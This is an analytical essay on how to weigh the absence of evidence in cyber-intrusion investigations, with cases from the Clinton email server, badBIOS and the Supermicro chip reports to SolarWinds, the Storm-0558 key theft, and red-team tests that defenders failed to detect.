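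The search could detect some break-ins, because it found one. According to FBI documents described in Business Insider's *FBI: Hackers compromised at least one email account on Clinton's server*, someone got into the account of a member of Bill Clinton's staff on 5 January 2013. The intruder used Tor, a service that hides where a person is connecting from, and browsed emails, folders and attachments. The FBI never identified the intruder, but it found the visit because the three internet addresses involved matched known Tor exit points. This doesn't show whether the search would have detected a state agency, which might have removed records of its connections or entered by another route.

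The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the investigation two years later. *A Review of Various Actions by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2018) quotes the FBI's closing memorandum, which said that forensic analysis "did not find evidence confirming" that anyone had compromised Clinton's server systems by cyber means. The agent who did the analysis did not think there was any way to be 100% sure, but he was "fairly confident that there wasn't an intrusion".

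The agent sounds more reassuring than Comey, but their opinions are compatible. If the chance of an intrusion was, say, 15%, Comey could call one possible and the agent could be fairly confident that there had been none. They were also talking about slightly different things. The agent was asked about the servers, while Comey's "possible" referred to Clinton's email account, which someone might have read through her phone or a foreign network without touching a server.

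We Meant Well's *Was Hillary Clinton's Email Hacked?* (2016) bases its argument on that kind of eavesdropping. The blog pointed out that Clinton visited 19 foreign locations in her first three months with an unencrypted email system, and that local intelligence services almost certainly monitored the wireless networks she used. It said that anyone who denied they had collected her email was calling them "complete amateurs". According to Business Insider, the server did lack a certificate to encrypt logins until late March 2009, about two months after it was set up. These reasons to suspect eavesdropping don't depend on a search that found nothing, and searching the server would have had almost no chance of detecting it. But the argument mainly shows what those services were able to do, and a competent service can still miss a particular phone.

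The FBI's search also had gaps. The inspector general found that investigators had not sought every device or email account that classified messages might have passed through, partly because they wanted to finish well before the election and partly because they expected to learn little. They also never asked for permission to review some highly classified material. In July 2025 Senator Charles Grassley released an appendix to the inspector general's report. According to The Washington Times (2025), the appendix showed that the FBI had obtained thumb drives from a source during the investigation. Richardson (2025), in *Clinton Email Investigation Omitted One Crucial Piece of Evidence, Declassified Report Finds*, reported that the FBI had written in a draft memo of May 2016 that reviewing the drives was necessary for a "thorough and complete investigation". The FBI never finalised the memo.

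These gaps are a reason to give the null result less weight, but they are not evidence of a break-in. Unreviewed drives might contain such evidence, but their contents can't count as evidence until somebody reads them.

### From "reasonably likely" to "possible"

Comey's first draft, which he sent to colleagues on 2 May 2016, made the stronger claim that it was "reasonably likely" that hostile actors had gained access to Clinton's private email account. Peter Strzok, a senior agent on the case, replied on the team's behalf on 17 May. He suggested it would be more accurate to say the FBI knew that foreign actors had obtained some of her emails, including at least one classified as Secret, by breaking into the private accounts of some of her staff. He thought a sophisticated foreign actor would probably have known about her domain and would be "competent enough not to leave a trace". He added,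 "But we have seen no direct evidence they did."

Strzok thus described a capable intruder without claiming that an intrusion had occurred. By 7 June the draft used "possible" instead of "reasonably likely". Later in June Comey's office added the passage about Clinton's use of email abroad, which at first mentioned an exchange with President Obama from an adversary's territory. The FBI removed that detail because it feared a privacy lawsuit, so the public heard a vaguer version of one of the better reasons to suspect an intrusion.

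The inspector general severely criticised Comey for making the statement without the Justice Department, but found no evidence that it resulted from bias. The softer wording may look like a favour to Clinton, because Strzok had exchanged messages hostile to her opponent, Donald Trump, but "possible" fits the forensic agent's opinion better than "reasonably likely" does. It is still a very loose word, since it covers a 2% chance as well as a 60% one, and Comey gave no figure.

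### How "possible" became "very likely"

The New York Times' *Hillary Clinton's Email Was Probably Hacked, Experts Say* (2016) reported that experts and federal investigators "immediately understood" Comey to mean that someone had very likely breached the account, but that the intruders were "far too skilled to leave evidence of their work". The article turned a claim about what the FBI could have seen into a claim about what had happened, and it left out the state of the servers as a cause of the missing traces.

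The article did discuss the servers' weak security, but as a reason hackers could get in. It described the system as wide open to the Russians, the Chinese and an array of others. If so, a hacker wouldn't have needed much skill, and some of those who got in would presumably have been clumsy. The lack of traces is evidence that at least the clumsy ones didn't get in, unless the records were too poor to show a break-in.

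Adam Segal, a specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, told the newspaper that the FBI seemed to think a breach more likely than not. He reasoned that sophisticated attackers would have known about the account, would have targeted it and "would not have been seen". The first two points support a breach, though he still needed to show that the attackers had succeeded. The third only explains how a breach could have happened without investigators finding evidence of it. Segal's guess about the FBI had some basis, since Comey's unpublished first draft had said something close to it, but Comey's team had already decided that the evidence did not support that wording.

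Outlets with very different politics made similar changes. The conservative Washington Free Beacon used the headline "FBI: 'Hostile Actors' Likely Hacked Clinton Email Secrets", although its first paragraph reported that there was no direct evidence that spies had hacked the servers. The headline is defensible if it refers to the emails that hackers found in other people's accounts. The left-wing Truthout wrote that the FBI had revealed that foreign hackers had "likely" compromised the server, but two paragraphs later quoted Comey as saying "possible". On the day of Comey's statement, the security site Dark Reading accurately reported that the FBI had found no evidence of a break-in but thought sophisticated attackers might have broken in undetected.

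Clinton had made the opposite mistake. At a news conference in March 2015, she claimed that "there were no security breaches", which nobody could have known. Fortune (2016) compared this claim with Comey's statement. Her campaign's website made the more careful claim that there was no evidence of a breach, although the FBI later found the break-in to the staff member's account.

News articles in August 2018 made the much more definite allegation that a Chinese state-owned company had hacked the server and inserted code that forwarded nearly all of Clinton's emails to the company, according to a staff memo from the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley (2019). After President Trump tweeted about the story, the FBI said it had not found any evidence that the servers were compromised, according to SecurityWeek. Senate staff who looked into the matter learned that an email address in the name of Carter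 Heavy Industries was tied to all but about four of the 30,000 emails under review. The Washington Times (2019) reported that they could not determine whether the address was evidence of a hack.

This was a better kind of claim than the one in the New York Times, because it implied specific evidence that investigators should find. They could try to trace the address to its owner and ask whether an administrator had set it up for an innocent purpose. But an intruder who left an address on almost every email would not be too skilled to leave evidence. Anyone who used both stories to argue that someone had hacked Clinton was relying on two very different descriptions of the intruder.

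### Who gains from a sophisticated intruder

Ben Buchanan's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*, published by the Belfer Center, examines the habit of praising intruders. One example is TalkTalk, a British telecommunications company that suffered several breaches in 2015. The company called one "sophisticated and coordinated" and another a "significant and sustained" attack. In at least one of the breaches, the intruders reportedly used a method that was many years old, and the police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old.

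Buchanan explains why a company would describe its attackers this way. Disclosure laws increasingly require companies to admit losing customer data, and losing it to brilliant opponents is less embarrassing than losing it through basic neglect. A company with cyber insurance may also have a stronger claim if it can present the breach as beyond its control. Security firms attract attention by publishing reports on impressive enemies, a genre critics have called "Advanced Persistent Marketing".

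Buchanan proposes judging intruders' skill by their tools, how they stayed in a system after its owner tried to remove them, how fast they worked and what mistakes they made. For example, Equation, a group that the security company Kaspersky exposed in 2015, could hide code in the built-in software of hard drives, where it survived even if the owner wiped the disk. That is good evidence of skill because investigators had the code. Nobody can apply these tests to an intruder who has left no tools, logs or mistakes to examine, so anyone who calls such an intruder sophisticated is assuming that he exists.

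Companies like TalkTalk praise their intruders after finding a breach. The "two kinds of companies" formula can be useful to security vendors before any breach is found, because it implies that every company needs a search, even if it has just had one. Alperovitch left McAfee and co-founded CrowdStrike, which sells intrusion detection, so the formula was very good for business, though he may well have believed it.

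Government agencies have incentives to exaggerate too. Lin, in *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace*, describes analysts who feel obliged to give policymakers the worst case and who know that policymakers consider very uncertain assessments useless. Exaggeration is most likely when information is scarce, as it usually is for cyber weapons. An analyst can estimate the top speed of an enemy's tank from her own side's tanks, but she has to inspect malicious software to know what it can do. If she considers only what an adversary might be able to do, she in effect assumes that he makes no mistakes. She knows her own side's defences and expects them to perform about as well as usual. Lin points out that an evenly matched adversary will always look superior in such a comparison.

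Other scholars describe this as threat inflation. Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins, in *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), compared warnings about cyberattacks with the case for war against Iraq, and complained that officials asked the public to accept both without evidence it could check. They also warned that defence contractors and politicians stood to gain from the money such warnings bring. Robert M. Lee and Thomas Rid, in *OMG Cyber!* (2014), gave thirteen reasons why hype about cybersecurity leads to bad policy. In *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity* (2015), Jon Lindsay accepted that China was actively infiltrating foreign networks but doubted that its companies could make good use of everything it stole. If he was right, the damage was smaller than even a correct count of hacked companies would suggest.

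These incentives are a reason to ask for evidence, but they don't prove that a particular claim is false. Buchanan considers the security firm Mandiant's 2013 report on a Chinese military hacking unit solid, although it brought the firm a lot of publicity. Comey's FBI had an incentive to make Chinese hacking sound frightening in 2014, but in 2016 it weakened its draft statement about the Clinton server.

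### Companies that really did not know

Comey could reply that the formula was only a blunt way of making the true point that many organisations had intruders without knowing it. Intruders stayed in some of Shady RAT's victims for more than two years. The New York Times article reported that Russian intruders had been inside the State Department's unclassified email system since at least 2007, and that the department did not purge the system until late 2014. Buchanan mentions Project Sauron, a set of spying tools whose operators changed their methods for each target and were not publicly detected for at least five years. Comey may also have known of companies that were unaware of intrusions from the FBI's own cases, which he could not discuss on television.

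This is a good reply to anyone who takes a company's silence as proof that it is safe. It supports a high prior that large companies with valuable secrets have been hacked, and a low estimate of how likely their usual searches are to find an intruder. But investigators eventually found traces of all these intruders, which is why they can be cited as examples. These cases cannot show what share of the companies that found nothing also had intruders.

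Suppose Chinese hackers had broken into 60% of big companies, and a company's search had a 50% chance of detecting a break-in. If the search found nothing, the chance that the company had been hacked should fall from 60% to about 43%. Under Comey's formula, it would be 100% whether or not the search found anything.

He could have estimated the proportion of big companies that had been hacked, which other people could then check. Investigators could choose companies at random, examine each with methods whose detection power they had measured, and correct the count for the intruders they expected to miss. Some companies would probably turn out to have had intruders for years. The estimate would also have to include companies that nobody had broken into.

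## The computer implants that no examiner found

Comey's formula covered so many companies that nobody could have checked it. Two other well-known claims from the same decade were about particular machines that an examiner could inspect. In 2013 a Canadian security consultant reported malware that could spread between unconnected computers. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had planted tiny chips on the circuit boards of Supermicro, an American server maker. Outside examiners found neither the malware nor the chips, and in both cases people had explanations ready for why examiners would find nothing.

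### badBIOS

The consultant was Dragos Ruiu, who organises security conferences and founded Pwn2Own, a hacking contest. He called the malware badBIOS, after the BIOS, the firmware that starts a PC. According to Security Art Work (2013), a security blog, he had seen the first symptoms on a MacBook three years earlier. The Register's *Indestructible, badass rootkit BadBIOS* (2013) reported his claims that it infected Windows, Mac and Linux machines, survived a rewrite of the firmware and spread through USB sticks. He said it also reached air-gapped computers, which have no network connection, by sending ultrasonic sound from one machine's loudspeakers to another's microphone.

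In *badBIOS*, Schneier repeated Ruiu's reason for suspecting that the infected computers were communicating by sound. Ruiu said encrypted data kept flowing to and from a machine that had no obvious connection but stood near another infected one. The flow continued after he took out the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth cards and unplugged the power cord, and stopped when he removed the speaker and microphone. He had reported a positive result, which would have been good evidence if another researcher had repeated it.

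Softpedia's *BadBIOS Malware* quotes Jacob Kaplan-Moss, a software developer, who estimated that sound could carry about 600 bytes per second. At that rate, sending a one-megabyte program would take 28 minutes, which is slow but possible over three years. His better objection was that anyone could test the claim with a cheap microphone and that Ruiu had not tried. Ruiu did tell New Scientist that he had recorded high-frequency signals between his computers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *BadBIOS*. But ordinary electronics can also whine at high frequencies, so the recording would have to contain recognisable data to support his claim.

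Ruiu also published a list of file fingerprints, short codes that show whether two people have the same file, and supplied a copy of his BIOS for others to examine. Softpedia reported that Igor Skochinsky, an expert on hidden malware, found nothing suspicious in the BIOS copy. Tavis Ormandy, another respected researcher, found nothing suspicious in font files and disk images and advised Ruiu to relax. Dark Reading's *Research Into BIOS Attacks Underscores Their Danger* (2013) reported that by mid-November Ruiu had given hard drive images to other researchers, none of whom had confirmed the problem. Plato noted in *Is badBIOS for Real?* that Arrigo Triulzi, a firmware specialist, could not reproduce the findings either.

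Ruiu's description already included some of the explanations for these failures. He said that when he burned suspicious files to a CD, they disappeared from the disc. HITB's *4 reasons BadBIOS isn't real* opens with a summary that describes the malware as able to erase its tracks when someone examined it. Ruiu also suggested that he was holding back details until software makers had fixed the flaws the malware used. Jacob Appelbaum, a privacy activist, hinted that the American, Canadian and British signals intelligence agencies were responsible. Malwarebytes, an antivirus company, admitted in *badBIOS* (2013) that nobody had proved or even reviewed any of it, then added, "But it's not been proven untrue, either."

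Malware that erases its tracks could defeat a search on an infected computer. But once Skochinsky had a copy on his own machine, nothing on Ruiu's could alter it. To escape detection, the malware would have had to give Ruiu a false copy. An examiner can avoid this problem by reading the firmware chip with a separate device and comparing the contents with the manufacturer's version. A reader commenting on *Happy Halloween* (McRee, 2013) complained that nobody had done a simple comparison of this kind.

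Each explanation also required the malware to do more, which made it less probable to begin with. The security researcher Robert Graham went through the claims one at a time and called everything Ruiu described "plausible". But abilities that are each plausible can be implausible together. If each of six abilities had a 70% chance of working on Ruiu's machines, and the six were independent, the chance that all of them worked would be about 12%. Builders who could manage one would probably be good at the others, so the true figure should be higher, but it can't be higher than 70%. Orla Cox of the security company Symantec said that if badBIOS could cross air gaps by sound, it would be the most sophisticated malware her company had seen.

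The claim therefore predicted several things that other people could look for:

| If badBIOS was real | Who could have seen it | What they reported in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Altered firmware in Ruiu's computers | Anyone with a direct copy of the chip's contents | Skochinsky found nothing suspicious in the copy Ruiu supplied |
| Data in ultrasonic sound | Anyone with a microphone near two infected machines | Ruiu said he had recorded signals, but nobody else confirmed them |
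| Strange traffic from USB sticks | Anyone with a USB analyser | Ruiu said he was waiting for expensive equipment, though critics said analysers were fairly cheap |
| A second victim | Other computer owners and antivirus companies | Nobody else had come across it |

The lack of a second victim is weaker evidence than it looks. *How Many Million BIOSes Would You Like To Infect*, a later paper on firmware security, argues that people had not detected BIOS malware because they were not looking for it. That plausibly explains why antivirus companies had nothing to report, but not why Skochinsky found nothing, since he was examining firmware from a machine that Ruiu believed was infected.

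People did find firmware malware when they looked for it. ESET's *LoJax* (2018) described what it called the first malware found in real use in UEFI, the modern successor to the BIOS, and attributed it to Sednit, a well-known espionage group. The discovery made it more likely that such malware had been in use earlier, but it did not show that Ruiu's laptops were infected.

People also gave Ruiu's account a lot of weight because he was a named witness with a good reputation. Schneier at first thought the story was a hoax, then took it seriously because other people did. Dan Goodin, the journalist who made it famous, said that many details still sounded far-fetched to him but that many of Ruiu's peers found them believable. If those peers were also relying on one another, their agreement added little. Ruiu had witnessed only odd behaviour, such as settings that changed and USB sticks that stopped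 working. Computers do this for many reasons, and a machine that crashes at random and logs nothing may just be overheating.

### The chips on Supermicro's boards

In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek published "The Big Hack", which alleged that the Chinese military had planted disguised chips on equipment bound for American military and intelligence agencies and companies such as Apple (Meyer, 2018, *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships*).

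*Modchips of the State*, a talk by the security researcher Trammell Hudson, sets out the main claims and examines whether they were technically possible. Bloomberg reported that testers had found a chip not much bigger than a grain of rice that was not in the board's design, and that Amazon had told the authorities. The chip was reportedly connected to the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators control a server remotely, even when the server is off. One official said the attack had eventually affected almost 30 companies. Three people inside Apple said the company had also found malicious chips in 2015 and reported them to the FBI.

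All the sources were anonymous. Bloomberg said 17 people had confirmed "the manipulation of Supermicro's hardware and other elements of the attacks", including six current and former national security officials. If each of the 17 had examined a board, their accounts would be very strong evidence, but we can't tell from this wording how many had seen a chip or how many were repeating the same briefing. The article's picture of the chip was an artist's illustration.

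Nearly everyone the report involved then publicly denied it. Amazon's head of security wrote that the company had never found malicious chips in Supermicro boards and had not joined any investigation with the government. Tim Cook, the head of Apple, said, "This did not happen," and Apple added that it was under no gag order. Supermicro's chief executive told customers that, from everything the company knew and had seen, nobody had implanted a chip during manufacture. The US director of national intelligence said he had seen no evidence of the attack.

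Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, also counted the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre among those who had denied the story. But both agencies had said only that they had no reason to doubt the companies' statements, which an agency can say without examining any boards.

The companies had commercial reasons to deny the report even if it was true, but they could have declined to comment or issued a vague statement. A specific denial would have done Apple or Amazon serious harm if somebody later produced a chip. Suppose there was a 20% chance that both companies would issue such flat denials if the report was true, and that they were certain to do so if it was false. The denials should then have cut the odds that the report was true to a fifth of what they were before.

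### Searching the boards

Sophia D'Antoine, working with River Loop Security, took apart a Supermicro board and found places where the printed labels did not match the parts. One part sat where the design had only a test point, but an X-ray showed that it was an inductor, a harmless coil. Hudson pointed out that Supermicro leaves spare positions on its boards for different versions, so an outsider can't easily tell an intended part from a suspicious one.

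Supermicro hired an outside investigations firm for a larger search. The firm tested samples of current and older boards, including versions sold to Apple and Amazon, and also checked software and design files. Prucková's *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)* records that the firm found no malicious chips. Supermicro was paying for the work and badly needed a clean result, but testing a sample was a sensible way to start.

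How much such a search can show depends on which boards the attackers altered. If they altered 1% of all boards, and examiners checked 300 random boards with a method that finds 80% of the chips, the examiners would miss every chip about 9% of the time, so a clean result would be strong evidence against the attack. But if the attackers altered only the boards in a few shipments to Apple, examiners could take apart thousands of boards from other shipments and learn nothing about it. The boards most worth examining were those in the servers that Apple and Amazon had used, which the two companies were best placed to check.

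The chip might also have been very hard to detect. Hudson explained that an examiner could read a server's stored firmware with a separate device and still miss an implant that changed the data only as the server started. Watching the controller's own network port might not help either, since a good implant could send stolen data out through the server's normal traffic. Someone who believed in the implants could cite these limits after every clean test, and so keep lowering the assumed chance that a test would find one.

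A chip hidden from software can still be found in other ways. Hudson noted that an X-ray would reveal a chip between the layers of a board, or one disguised as a simpler part. Factories photograph the bare layers and test the wiring, so attackers who changed either would have to evade those inspections or tamper with them. Workers on the production line would have seen parts and tools that did not belong there. A factory also rarely knows which customer will get a standard board, so some altered boards would probably have gone to customers who were not targets, and they might have found the chips.

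Bloomberg reported that Amazon's testers had found one of the chips and Apple had found several. Someone who believes the story therefore can't explain the lack of a specimen by the skill of the Chinese, and has to say that the people who had the chips kept quiet, either by choice or because the government made them. In November 2018 Schneier called the attack plausible but not real, partly because someone would already have published a photograph if large numbers of boards had malicious chips. If each of 30 affected companies had only a 5% chance of leaking a picture, the chance that none leaked would be 21%. But one secrecy order could have silenced many of them together, so 21% may be too low.

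### Bloomberg's follow-up in 2021

In February 2021 the same two journalists published "The Long Hack", a wider account of tampering with Supermicro's products. According to Data Center Dynamics' summary, the article claimed that the Pentagon had found in 2010 that thousands of its servers were sending network data to China, that a similar incident had occurred at Intel in 2014, and that the FBI had begun monitoring a small group of Supermicro employees in 2012. Bloomberg attributed its account of the federal scrutiny to 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials. It also quoted several technology employees who said that the FBI had briefed them.

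Sources willing to talk about FBI briefings were an improvement on the sourcing in 2018. But people who attended a briefing can confirm only what the FBI told them, and a real investigation of some employees would not show that they had done anything wrong. The new incidents were also of different kinds. In Bloomberg's account, the hackers reached Intel through an infected software update from Supermicro, which would be a serious intrusion but does not require an extra chip. If the Intel story is true, Supermicro was a useful target, which makes the 2018 claim only somewhat more likely.

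Supermicro (2021) called the article a "mishmash of disparate and inaccurate allegations" and quoted the National Security Agency (NSA) as standing by its 2018 comments and saying that it "cannot confirm" that the incident, or the response Bloomberg described, had ever occurred. That is much weaker than a denial, but the NSA helps protect military networks and would have had a good chance of hearing about thousands of compromised Pentagon servers.

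Readers came to very different conclusions. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, remained sceptical. But Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, repeated the new claims as fact, although his earlier objection about the missing photograph had, if anything, become stronger in the intervening two years. By then the public evidence on the chips was as follows:

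| If Chinese agents had planted the chips | Who could have seen it | What was public by February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| A chip that is not in the design | Amazon's testers, Apple, outside laboratories | No specimen or photograph, and a clean audit |
| Unexplained traffic to China | Network staff at the affected organisations | Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's servers, without the records |
| Other victims | Almost 30 companies | Denials from Apple and Amazon |
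| A named witness who had examined a chip | Engineers, investigators, factory staff | People who described briefings |

Other facts fit either story. Apple stopped buying from Supermicro in 2016, for reasons it called unrelated. Supermicro moved its manufacturing out of China, which a company might do to protect itself or to calm its customers. At least some American agencies kept buying its products, though Prucková notes that this was reportedly for unclassified purposes.

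### Showing that an attack is possible

Supermicro overreached when it argued in its defence that an outsider could hardly make such an implant work without secret knowledge of the board. Hudson showed otherwise with a rough prototype that changed what a server's management controller did as it started. It worked only about one time in 80, but he considered the remaining problems ordinary engineering. Similarly, soon after the badBIOS story, researchers built a network that sent data between computers by sound. Infosecurity Magazine's *Research Shows Air-Gap Hopping Super Trojan BadBIOS Is Possible* explains that their method got data out of an already infected machine but did not show how to infect one.

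The probability that someone carried out an attack is the probability that it is possible, multiplied by the probability that someone did it if it is possible. Suppose an engineer thought there was a 25% chance that an implant like the one in Bloomberg's report could work, and a 20% chance that Chinese agents had planted it if it could. She would have put the report's probability at 5%. Hudson's prototype could raise the 25% to 100%, and so raise the report's probability to 20%, but further work on the prototype could not raise it above that. She would need evidence about what Chinese agents did to raise it further.

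Leaked NSA documents provide better support because they describe what a state actually did. According to documents Edward Snowden released, the agency intercepted shipments of computer equipment, opened the boxes, installed implants and sent the equipment on to its targets. Schneier's *DEITYBOUNCE* reproduces a leaked catalogue entry for a Dell server firmware implant that operators could install remotely or by intercepting the machine. Given this evidence, it would be wrong to dismiss a report of hardware tampering as fantasy, and it is reasonable to suspect that China has tried it too.

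But the NSA's method differs from the one in Bloomberg's report. Hudson argued that a spy agency wants an implant to be concealed, to reach only its target and to have a plausible cover story if somebody finds it. Interception can meet all three conditions, but tampering in a factory meets only the first, because altered boards may go to anyone and a chip between the layers of a board is hard to explain away. The documents therefore raise the probability of interception more than that of the factory operation Bloomberg described. The public also learned about the NSA's implants from the agency's own documents, which shows that a hidden implant can come to light without anyone finding one on a circuit board.

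## Real intrusions that went unnoticed, and how they were discovered

In December 2020 the security company FireEye found that a supplier had unknowingly shipped its customers software containing an implant, similar to the hardware implant that examiners had looked for on Supermicro's boards. Thousands of organisations had installed the software months earlier without noticing the implant. So state intruders can stay hidden in well-defended networks. Such cases give some idea of how often a search misses an intruder who is there, but they don't show that any other network has one.

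### SolarWinds

The supplier was SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software helps administrators manage their networks. Kevin Mandia, then the head of FireEye, described the operation to senators in a session published as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2022). The intruders changed the build process, the last step before the code becomes a product, rather than the source code. In October 2019 they added harmless code as a test to see whether it would reach the finished software. From March 2020 they used the same route to send out an implant that gave them a way into customers' networks. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded it while following the standard security advice to install updates.

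FireEye found the implant about nine months after its release and 14 months after the dry run. Until then, SolarWinds, its customers and the American government, which spends billions of dollars on cybersecurity, had all missed it. Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network* reported that the intruders were in FireEye's own network for months before anyone there spotted them.

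Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, described the alert that exposed the intruders. In late November 2020, FireEye's systems flagged that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. This is common when a popular new phone comes out, and according to Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*, the alert was at first graded "severity-zero", apparently the lowest grade. But FireEye asked the employee, who had not registered the phone. The company then put about 100 people on the investigation. After following nearly every other lead on how the intruders got in, they examined a SolarWinds server, took the whole Orion platform apart and found the implant. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published ways to detect the implant the next day.

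FireEye had the motive Buchanan describes for praising its intruders, but other people could examine the code, and the dry run and the altered build process are good evidence of skill. Even so, the intruders exposed themselves by registering a phone, and their care with the implant could not hide that registration.

Two senators on the committee, Mark Warner and Marco Rubio, wondered whether the operation would still have been running if FireEye had ignored the alert. It might have been. Mandia said the victims did not know anyone had broken in until law enforcement or a business partner told them.

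The intruders used the implant to go further into only a small share of the 18,000 networks. CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies* counted nine American government agencies among the victims, and Warner put the total at 100 or so companies and agencies. If one victim in 100 found the intruders unaided, a rough estimate is that the average victim had a 1% chance of catching them during those months. A victim that had noticed nothing by the autumn of 2020 should therefore have lowered its odds of having an intruder by only a hundredth. Even 1% may be too high an estimate for other operations, because nobody has a record of the operations that no victim noticed.

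The chance that somebody would notice was much higher than the chance that any particular victim would. If each of 100 victims independently has a 1% chance of catching the intruders, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. One detection was enough here, because FireEye's discovery exposed the operation everywhere. A spy who breaks into a single company with tools he uses nowhere else doesn't run that risk. SolarWinds therefore supports the fear of a narrow, quiet intrusion more than the fear that one operation has gone unnoticed across a whole industry for years.

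Finding nothing also became much more informative once people knew what to look for. An Orion customer that found no intrusion in November 2020 had learned almost nothing. In January 2021 the same customer could check its machines against FireEye's published descriptions of the implant, and a clean result was good evidence that the implant wasn't there. It was weaker evidence that the intruders weren't there, since they had also broken into organisations that didn't use SolarWinds' products.

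### The stolen Microsoft key

In May and June 2023 a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the American commerce secretary and the ambassador in Beijing. It took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of government officials and private experts that investigated major incidents. Its deputy chair, Dmitri Alperovitch, had once said that all large companies had intruders, though some didn't know it yet.

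When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a token, a piece of data that mail servers accept as proof of identity if it carries a valid digital signature. Storm-0558 had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign these tokens, so it could forge its own. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's software, tokens signed with it also gave access to company and government accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but did not.

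The State Department noticed first. Its security staff had three years of experience with odd mailbox access and had written their own alert, called Big Yellow Taxi. The alert relied on a log of mailbox access, which the staff used to learn which programs normally opened which mailboxes. On 16 June 2023 it went off several times. The activity could have been normal, and the alert had been wrong before, but the staff investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day. The intruders had been reading mail since at least 15 May. They may have started earlier, because that date came from logs that companies usually keep for only 30 days.

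The department had the log because it paid for one of Microsoft's more expensive licences. Few, if any, of the other victims paid for that licence, and few organisations that had the log studied it closely. CIO Dive reported that Microsoft made the enhanced logs free in July 2023, after lawmakers criticised it for charging extra.

CISA, the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency, later imitated the intruders' method and concluded that they could not have avoided leaving entries in this log. CISA and the FBI considered the group highly sophisticated, but that did not help it here, because Microsoft's own servers wrote the entries. Whether a search was likely to miss the group depended largely on which licence the victim had bought.

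Only one of the 22 organisations, or about 5%, noticed the intruders unaided. That average combines very different chances, since the State Department probably had a good chance of noticing them and most of the others had almost none. A company that has found no intruders can judge how much that means by checking which logs it had and who read them.

Microsoft then assigned teams to investigate 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key, including that an insider had stolen it when Microsoft created it and that a quantum computer had broken the encryption. In a September 2023 post, Microsoft said the most probable explanation was that a signing system had crashed in April 2021, the automatic crash record had included the key, and the group had found that record through an engineer's account it had compromised the same year. Soon afterwards Microsoft realised that it had never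 found a crash record containing the key. It corrected the post in March 2024, after repeated questions from the board.

The board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when Storm-0558 had taken the key, and that it lacked the logs or other forensic data to find out. If the group took the key during the 2021 break-in, as Microsoft suspects, the theft stayed hidden for about two years.

Microsoft also found no sign that anyone had broken into its identity system, which issues the tokens. By itself, this would have been some evidence that the key was safe, but Microsoft knew it wasn't because somebody was using it to forge tokens. The case is a very good example of how a theft can leave no trace at the scene. But it was reasonable to believe in the theft because of the forged tokens, and the missing traces added no support.

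The tokens also gave Microsoft a far better way to find victims. Its own systems stopped signing with the key once Microsoft disabled it, so any later use had to be hostile. Microsoft could then search its records for that key's signature and identify the victims with high confidence.

Other groups have stayed much longer. In February 2024, American and allied agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group that had broken into critical infrastructure operators, had kept access to some victims for at least five years. It relied mostly on ordinary accounts and the victims' own administrative tools, so a search for malicious programs would have found little.

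### Tests with an intruder known to be present

Nobody knows how many real intrusions defenders have missed. Tests avoid this problem, because if a company hires a red team to break in and its security staff find nothing, they have certainly missed the red team.

CISA ran such a test at a large, unnamed federal agency in 2023 and published the results in 2024. Its red team imitated hackers working for a state. The testers got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had failed to patch for three months, and separately by sending deceptive emails to employees. They took control of the agency's Windows network and moved from there into a partner organisation's network. After five months the agency's security centre still hadn't detected the testers, so they told the centre they were there.

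The agency missed several chances to detect the testers. Its security software caught several of their tools, including the program in the first successful email, but reading those alerts was not always part of the staff's daily routine. A fault in one tool produced 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in an afternoon, and the agency's monitoring did not mark it as unusual. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange behaviour on the network without the security centre knowing. The testers could watch the investigation, so they reinstalled their software somewhere else. The agency also kept many of its logs for only 60 to 90 days, so if an intruder stayed for five months, the record of his arrival could be gone before he left.

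Once the testers had reached their first goals, they tried to get caught by switching to a wider range of methods, many of them typical of less sophisticated attackers. The security centre still did not find them. So at this agency, as on Clinton's servers, finding nothing was hardly any evidence of an intruder's skill.

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*, a 2018 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found similar failures of detection in weapons. It reviewed records of Defense Department tests on weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. In some tests, nobody detected the test team. One team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing. Operators also missed another team that was deliberately "noisy" and made no attempt to hide.

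In several cases, operators missed intrusions that their equipment had detected or recorded. One intrusion alarm correctly identified the testers, but the operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red. Several systems recorded the testers' activity in logs that nobody read. When one team rebooted a weapon system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because the system often crashed for no apparent reason.

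These results are hard to turn into a detection rate for other organisations. CISA tested one agency, and even a security centre that catches such a team 80% of the time will miss it one time in five. Missing the testers in three independent tests would be much stronger evidence of poor detection, because a centre with an 80% detection rate would do so less than 1% of the time. GAO covered more tests but described individual failures and gave no overall detection rate. Those tests were also of unfinished weapons, whose operators are not full-time network defenders. A technology company with a well-staffed security centre should do better.

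Real state intruders have advantages the testers lacked. CISA's team left the system logs intact so the agency could learn from them. Most of the weapons tests lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours, whereas a state can spend years on a target. The teams in GAO's reports also mostly used simple or moderately advanced methods.

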